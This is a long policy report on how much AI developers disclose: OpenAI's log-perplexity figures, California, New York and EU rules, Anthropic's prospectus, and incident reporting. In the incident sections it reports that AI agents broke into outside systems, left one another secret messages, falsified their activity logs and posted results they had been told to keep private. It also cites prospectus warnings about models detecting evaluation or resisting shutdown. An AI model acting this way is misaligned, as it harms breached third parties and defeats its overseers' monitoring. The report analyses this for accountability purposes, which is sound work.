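On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of text or code). It reports how well successive models predict a set of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Frontier developers usually treat such numbers as trade secrets.

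The measure is log-perplexity. For each token in the test set, the company records the probability p that the model gave to the correct one, and then averages:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 80% once and 20% the next time would score about 0.92, close to GPT-4's score. The third column below converts OpenAI's scores into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

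| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects major new abilities |

The post also contains information that companies rarely volunteer about unreleased models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the accompanying graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model.

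The flat stretch before GPT-5.2 also shows how much the measure misses. Models improved greatly over those years, mostly through training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that log-perplexity does not capture gains from such reasoning. He also points out that the measure does not correspond to any practical task, that companies use different test data, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

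Outsiders have been able to check very little of this. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base model on the same test set and reported a score of 0.819. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. The result shows that another company can run the test, but Microsoft did not retest OpenAI's models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that comparable details from other developers were not available as of late November.

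The curve itself is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Outsiders also have to trust that later models did not train on close copies of the test code, because they would need the private code and the training data to check.

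OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. This is probably the most important claim in the post for anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development, but outsiders cannot test it. Anthropic publishes a figure for how much of its research Claude leads, while OpenAI publishes a result of its research. If each company published both, outsiders could at least see whether pretraining improves faster as models take over more of the work.

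Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own log-perplexity figures but thinks securities law may be preventing this. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. If it released an important number now, investors could ask why the number was missing from its registration statement, the legal filing that precedes a share sale. The same filing gives a reason to read companies' essays with care, because Anthropic states there that its chief executive's public call for the industry to pace frontier development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

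Pachocki wants developers to agree not to exceed limits based on log-perplexity and other measures until their ability to monitor AI systems reaches a certain milestone. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Verification would matter far more under such an agreement than it does now, because a developer close to the limit would have a reason to report a worse score than its model achieved, and outsiders could not detect this without access to the model and the test data.

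## What the law makes developers disclose

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Several of them had already written one voluntarily. A company that ignores its framework now breaks the law, but it decides how much the framework promises, and a vague one is easier to comply with. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic built version 3.0 of its policy around flexibility, California has less to enforce against Anthropic.

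### California and New York

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

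Those duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Harm to thousands of users in separate incidents, for instance from bad medical advice, would fall outside the definition.

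A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The basic report is thin, covering such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card. Google's delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably now be a breach if the model was above the computing threshold. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That claim would now have to mean that the model took 10^26 computing operations or fewer, which outsiders could rarely check.

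A limited release also counts as deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party for use. A cybersecurity model sold only to vetted customers therefore still needs a report. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation does not count, so a company can let METR evaluate an unreleased model without having to tell the public anything about it.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so a serious falsehood in one of Anthropic's risk reports, which began as a voluntary practice, could now lead to a penalty. Developers may redact the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what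 kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of these provisions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version is weaker than some earlier drafts because it omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

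New York's regulator will have somewhat more power than California's. Both states require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and just inform the state. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the regulator has to agree to a different schedule. New York's regulator may also share the summaries with other government bodies. California's SB 53 expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' reports, but it doesn't mention forwarding these summaries.

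Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, they must supply details including their business names, main owners and three contacts, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

### Europe, audits and the size of the fines

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models and imposes extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet those duties. Kwon and Casper treat the Act and the Code together because the Code largely determines when a signatory must assess a model and what it must send the regulator.

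| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model poses systemic risk |
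| What they must publish | A safety framework; a transparency report with each release | The same; the state also publishes a list of registered developers | A summary of training content |
| What goes to the authority | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally quarterly; critical safety incidents | The same, plus registration details | A safety framework; a detailed report on each model placed on the market; serious incidents; other documents on request |
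| Internal deployment | The framework must cover it, but a model used only internally needs no public report | The same | Probably covered, but untested |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | The Attorney General can sue; $1,000 a day for missing or false registration details | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditing, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. An auditor with access to a developer's records could check whether the company follows its published framework.

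The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, so it earned California's maximum penalty for a single violation roughly every 16 minutes and New York's daily fine for failing to register about once a second. The European maximum of three per cent of revenue is far higher, about $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that in California only the Attorney General can sue over a failure to disclose. An advocacy group that spots a missing report can complain to the state or the press, but it cannot sue the company under the act for failing to publish.

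### Which internal uses count

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how these laws treat internal deployment. The scope is unclear, companies assess systems at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and regulators cannot know what to ask for.

California and New York both require a developer's framework to explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. Neither law defines "extensively", which leaves the scope of the requirement unclear. The word could refer to how long the company uses the model, how many staff rely on it or how closely the company connects it to other systems. New York's amended text still contains no definition, but it lets the regulator make rules that might eventually supply one.

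The duty to send summaries to the state does not depend on this word, because it applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited the use. Its weakness is that it applies only once there is an assessment. A developer cannot avoid assessments entirely, because its framework must explain how it assesses internal risks and it must follow the framework. But it has wide discretion over how often and how thoroughly to test, so it may still act on the incentive not to test that Polinsky and Shavell described.

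The revenue threshold could matter more. A well-funded company could train a model above the computing threshold, use it only for its own research and sell almost nothing. With revenue below $500 million, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would not have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risk, and because it never released the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either. Its only main reporting duty would be to report critical safety incidents. California could change this. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and SB 53 directs it to make sure that the definition of a large developer covers "well-resourced" companies.

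Whether the European rules cover internal models depends on how several provisions are read together. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. Its rules for general-purpose models, however, refer to placing a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act connects the two by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in operational use would be covered, since companies normally connect them to tools and infrastructure. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that this exemption should not protect a company using AI to speed up the development of commercial products. They acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

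They suggest laws could instead cover a system based on what it does, for example if it has access to sensitive infrastructure or does important work the company relies on. That would track the danger well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the work. Regulators could more easily verify a threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

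### Models that change between reports

A company may release a product in numbered versions but change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change immaterial, none triggers a new disclosure. Both state laws leave the developer to define in its framework how much a model must change to require a new disclosure.

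The quarterly summaries make this less serious than it sounds, because the company must send them whether or not it thinks anything important has happened. But they are still slow. Anthropic's figure for research led by Claude climbed steeply between February and August 2026, and a regulator would have received about two summaries in that time. It would have noticed the trend if the summaries had included it, but the laws only require summaries of risk assessments and do not specify any measure of how much work the models do.

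The European Code requires a signatory to update its report on a model on set dates and also whenever the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the company gives it more tools or more computing power to run on. Event-based updates suit internal models better, since their abilities often depend on what the company connects them to. However, the company decides whether a change is material, and it may never judge any one of a long series of small changes to be material. Using both methods would help, since fixed dates can catch gradual change and a list of events can catch sudden change. Kwon and Casper also propose continuous records that a regulator could inspect, which would cost more and require officials who could understand them.

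### Regulators who do not know what to ask for

The gap in regulators' knowledge is the hardest to close by drafting laws better. Kwon and Casper use a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, to show why. The bill, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request. This power is much stronger than anything in SB 53, but officials could use it only on companies they knew to be covered. A company that kept its best model internal would give them little reason to ask, and could be in breach for years before anyone noticed. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance would not apply to that model either, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

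New York's register will show the state which large developers operate there and whom to contact, but it will not list their internal models. The quarterly summaries should give both states some idea of what those models can do. Neither law requires developers to disclose the evaluation data behind the summaries or provides for an independent check. An official who reads that a company found a low risk of losing control of its agents cannot tell from the summary whether the test was good.

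European regulators receive detailed evaluation results in the reports that companies must submit when they place a model on the market. But Kwon and Casper find that when a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes and reports of serious incidents.

Other industries have solved versions of this problem. American nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the regulator before and during testing. Both regulators also protect commercial secrets, so it is difficult to argue that confidentiality rules out closer inspection of AI developers. These precedents are less useful for deciding what inspectors should look for, because nuclear engineers agree far more about what makes a reactor safe than AI researchers do about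 what makes a model safe.

The ban on false statements should discourage the crudest kind of deception. But it works only if someone can discover that a statement was false, and the company's own staff are best placed to do that. Kwon and Casper therefore consider whistleblower protection essential to the rest of the system. SB 53 includes it, but the final RAISE Act does not.

### What the public has learned so far

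Requirements to publish information have so far benefited the public more than requirements to report it confidentially. Large developers must now keep their frameworks online and explain any material change within 30 days. In Europe, approaching fines seem to have prompted OpenAI to publish summaries of its training data.

In early 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports required by SB 53, had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Companies had to use interim contact details on the agency's website. A large developer on the normal schedule would have sent about three summaries of internal risk by October. Outsiders cannot read them, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and restricts access within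 the agency to staff who need to know.

From January 2027 the agency must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The law does not require it to publish anything about the quarterly summaries, not even how many it received or which companies sent them. New York's annual reports, which start a year later, may also include any information that the regulator considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That wording would let the regulator publish a general account of what companies report about internal use, but would not require it to. Without such an account, outsiders might never know if a state received an alarming summary and acted on it.

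### Confidential reviews in Washington

The federal government relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asked them to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. President Trump had earlier cancelled the signing of an initial order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The White House had completed a framework for testing the models by the beginning of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the framework or given a date for publication.

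The secrecy covers almost everything an outsider might want to know. The standards in the framework are confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it and called the process "productive". If he had said nothing, outsiders could not have known whether OpenAI had refused, had passed or was still negotiating.

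Such a review can still be very useful to the government, because testers can find a dangerous ability before customers do and officials can prepare for it. There are good reasons not to publish a method for extracting weapons advice from a model. It is harder to see why the names of participating companies or the government's general standards need to be secret. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework's release. It argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

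Because the order refers to release, a company may use a model internally for months before officials see it, and officials may never review a model that the company doesn't release. If the government tests a model only in the last 30 days before release, it learns little about the period when the company's own staff were relying on the model.

In late September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could see much more of a company's internal work than a government tester with a month's access to one model. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could withhold records from its auditor without breaking the law.

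### Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law has become an unexpected source of information about AI safety. A company's registration statement, which contains the prospectus, must describe the main risks to investors. Investors can sue if the document is materially misleading, so the company has a strong reason to include bad news.

A regulator also reads the document before the public does. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that during such a review, the commission's staff may ask a company to support its claims or say more about a risk, and companies often revise the text in response. Anthropic amended its draft confidentially five times before filing publicly on 26 October. Outsiders can compare the early draft with the public version for signs of what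 the regulator questioned, although some changes reflect new events. SB 53 provides for no such exchange over the summaries that California receives.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the finished filing at 335 pages, so risks take up more than a quarter of it. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), based on a draft seen a month earlier, reported that few if any public companies had ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

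Several of the warnings are about how well Anthropic can judge its own models. The draft stated that models may detect when the company is evaluating them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also warned that a model may develop unexpected abilities during training that the company discovers only after release, once they have caused a serious incident. These admissions are useful to readers of system cards because they apply to the test results reported there.

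Other passages in the prospectus concern the use of AI to build AI. CBS News reports that the prospectus acknowledges models could pass flaws on to their successors in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that development could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". SB 53's confidential summaries should cover much the same risk. In the prospectus, the company described it publicly but did not include the measurements a reader would need to judge how close it is.

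NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic admits in its prospectus that people may get around its automated filters and monitoring, or that it may disable them by accident. Checks on customers' identities also vary with how they gain access. According to the same article, the prospectus describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds that the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can happen when AI acts with too much freedom. The hacking campaign and the recent incidents were already public.

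Risk factors need careful reading, because lawyers write them partly to protect the company by making it harder for investors to claim later that nobody warned them. Lawyers usually write "could", which covers both problems the company has seen in its own tests and problems it only imagines. For example, the prospectus warns about models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, but someone who had read only the prospectus would struggle to tell how often Anthropic had observed such behaviour, in which models and under what conditions.

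The prospectus also treats danger mainly as a threat to the business. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. His complaint is compatible with the Reuters account. The warning of extinction is highly unusual for a share offering, but most of the 93 pages concern more common problems, such as chip supplies and keeping staff.

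The financial pages may be the more revealing part of Anthropic's prospectus. The company had published nothing about its computing power when Wan and colleagues scored its disclosures in 2025. The prospectus shows that it has committed about $111 billion to Google's cloud services, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX's AI business. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate how large the company's future models might be, but they cannot tell how much capacity will go to internal research and how much to serving customers.

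The draft disclosed less about safety spending. Wang and Soni found that it described safety work as "resource-intensive" without disclosing how much the company spends on it. The nearest public figure came from Anthropic itself that September, when it said safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one sample week in July. A single week chosen by the company is weak evidence of its usual practice.

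Securities law also leaves much to each company's judgement of what matters to investors. Although SpaceX has a rocket business as well as owning xAI, its prospectus devotes about 38 pages to risk factors, fewer than half as many as Anthropic's.

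## Incident reports and the time it takes for incidents to become known

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, whereas risk summaries and prospectuses describe what could. Ideally, the report comes out soon enough for someone outside the company to act on it. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached external computer systems without permission, and the public usually heard about it months later.

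### The parts of a reporting system

Incident reporting needs a definition of the events that count, a deadline, a rule for when the time limit starts, a recipient able to respond, and an analysis of the cause that other companies can learn from. A flaw in one part can make the others ineffective. For example, a 24-hour deadline does not apply to events the definition leaves out, and even a broad definition achieves little if the time limit starts only after the company has finished its own investigation.

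It is hard to get both a fast report and a good analysis. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines set as if the company already knew the root cause will produce premature and unreliable reports. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) addresses this by requiring several reports. The first covers the basic facts, including the dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must contain a root-cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

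California requires far less. On its form, a developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Such a report could alert an official to a problem, but it would rarely have enough detail to help another developer avoid the same one.

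### Definitions and deadlines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
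- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Only the last of the four definitions, the deception clause, can apply before anyone has come to harm. So if an agent broke into a company and copied its private data without injuring anyone, the incident would probably have to fall under that clause, unless the damage was enormous. The New York State Senate's amendment to the RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but sets a much shorter deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that this deadline is in the final law.

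| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights |
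| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient of the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

New York's wording is harder to evade than California's. A company in California could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event meets the definition. In New York, the reporting period starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The European Code also covers cases in which a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

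All three reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a company that fails to notice an incident doesn't yet have to report it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report them. California lets members of the public report incidents directly to the state. Its emergency office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

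It is unclear which companies California's duty covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers under the law in late January 2026. Anthropic, Google and Meta may have crossed the computing threshold without saying so, then or since. The European Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

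### Sharing among companies and public databases

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments, meant to prevent future harm. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. A law that requires a company to report an incident doesn't give anyone the staff or skills to respond to it.

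In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The first companies to take part were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements but does not name any, and outsiders cannot see what the companies share.

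The Forum also wants the sharing of near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, to be voluntary. It argues that a broad duty to report would make important cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. Both concerns are reasonable, but the Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting. Near misses can also give the earliest warning. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported that activity to a regulator in May, the regulator could at least have asked what the company was doing about it.

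*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers report both actual harms and near misses to government, independent experts and one another. To encourage reporting, only developers that contribute reports would receive them from other developers. This incentive might be weaker for a leading developer that expects its rivals to learn more from its reports than it learns from theirs.

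Public databases collect incidents that are already known. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* counted more than 2,000 reports in the AI Incident Database in 2024. The database covers tangible harms from systems already in use, but not near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs another database, the AI Incidents Monitor, and the European Commission (2025) wants EU incident reporting to match the organisation's framework where possible. Such databases help researchers find patterns across many cases. They do little to help outsiders learn sooner about a failure inside a company, because a database built on press reports cannot include the failure until a company, a victim or a journalist makes it public.

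### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The best-documented case began during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were.

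OpenAI didn't know either. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the effects of the attack. On 19 July it identified an attack on part of its own network and began revoking the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

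The public learned of the attack five days after it began and learned who was responsible after ten, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also puts the victim's wait at about ten days, while Willison's timeline suggests nine. Either way, Hugging Face had to defend itself and warn its users without knowing what it was dealing with.

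OpenAI staff gave further details at a security conference in August, revealing that the models had worked together through message boards, according to Fortune (2026). The company published its technical report later that month, 46 days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to a security monitoring tool.

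OpenAI could probably have noticed the behaviour sooner. According to its technical report, the guardrails it uses for public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. CyberScoop reports that the company has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause work automatically if the problem isn't resolved. When one of its agents reached an outside chatbot in September, OpenAI met the 30-minute standard, but the run continued for hours afterwards.

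### The 2026 cases compared

The table lists cases from 2026 in which a developer's agents reached outside systems. Dashes mark missing information. If only the month of an event is known, the delay is counted from the last or the first day of that month.

| Case | Event | First to detect it | Developer knew | Victim or authority told | Public told | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
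| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July, by Anthropic | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| OpenAI: test results posted on GitHub | By about 11 May | — | Before 20 July | — | 20 July, by OpenAI | At least 70 |
| OpenAI: German website | May | — | — | — | Early September, by Reuters | More than 90 |
| Google | May | — | — | — | About 19 September, after a press report | 111 to 141 |
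| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | — | By 10 September | 10 September | By 25 September, by OpenAI | Up to 99 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 5; 10 until OpenAI was named |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitor | The same day | — | By 25 September, by OpenAI | Up to 5 |
| Meta | — | — | — | — | Weeks after the Hugging Face attack, by Meta | — |

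Developers were the first to tell the public in five of the eight cases, journalists in two, and the victim in one. But at least five of the events happened between April and June, and the public heard about none of them until after Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. The others all became public over the next ten weeks or so.

There are two plausible explanations for this cluster. Companies might have known about the earlier events and kept quiet until the Hugging Face breach made silence harder to defend. Or the breach might have prompted them to search their logs and find intrusions they had missed. A reporting deadline would help with the first problem, while the second calls for better monitoring. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know when each developer learned of its incidents, and the column for those dates has some of the biggest gaps.

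The GitHub case looks more like a failure to disclose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. OpenAI recorded the misbehaviour, took the model out of internal use and later redeployed it with better safeguards. Taking it down was responsible, and nobody had ordered OpenAI to do it. But the company didn't tell the public about the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened. In May, two months before that disclosure, OpenAI had celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning the problem, which left people outside the company without an important fact about the model.

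Among the cases with usable dates, the longest delay in telling an authority was 84 days, for the Medicare portal event. That is nearly six times California's normal reporting period. OpenAI may not have noticed the event when it happened in June, so it did not necessarily withhold the information for all 84 days. If it did notice then, the delay is hard to excuse, because the owner of an affected system needs to know quickly whether anything is still wrong with it.

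Shorter deadlines would have made almost no difference in the Hugging Face case. If the breach had counted as a reportable incident and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the European Code and 4 August under California's. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. Legal deadlines matter more when no victim has a reason to speak up, or when the victims never notice the incident.

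The table probably understates how long incidents stay hidden, because it includes only those that came out. In late July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from the others did not mean they had none. Within about two months, Meta and Google had both acknowledged incidents. Outsiders still cannot estimate how many incidents remain undisclosed, and the number of disclosures is a poor guide to which company is safest. OpenAI has the most entries in the table, which could reflect weaker controls, more testing, closer scrutiny by journalists or more willingness to disclose.

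### No known report under SB 53

There is no public evidence that any developer reported one of these cases to California as a critical safety incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one involving the German website. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks that the Hugging Face breach would also fall outside New York's law and Illinois's SB 315, and that the bar is so high "that almost nothing qualifies".

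He is clearly right about the parts of the definition that require death, injury or catastrophic damage, but the clause on deception is less clear. It exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, although KQED and Mission Local both say the law excludes incidents during evaluations. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's investigation, the agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. That could well count as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The state would still have to find that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

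Snow also gave his opinion about two weeks before METR published those findings. If he based it on OpenAI's early statements, the state judged the incident before the most relevant evidence was public. The emergency office has defended its position more generally, telling Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

A developer might have filed a report about another case without anyone outside the government knowing, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state's first annual report, due in 2027, may show whether the state reviewed any incidents, but it won't name the companies. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it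 had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the July breach, but a company that contacts officials voluntarily can decide what to tell them and when.

The European trigger fits these cases better. A break-in at another company's production systems looks very much like a "serious cybersecurity breach", which a signatory would have to report within five days. Several of the other intrusions might also qualify, depending on how serious they were, but the GitHub post probably would not. However, the Code's application to unreleased models is untested, and the Commission had no power to enforce the rules at the time of the July attack. OpenAI's failure to notify the AI Office about the RubyGems incident also suggests that a wider definition does not guarantee a report.

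### Proposals for a wider trigger

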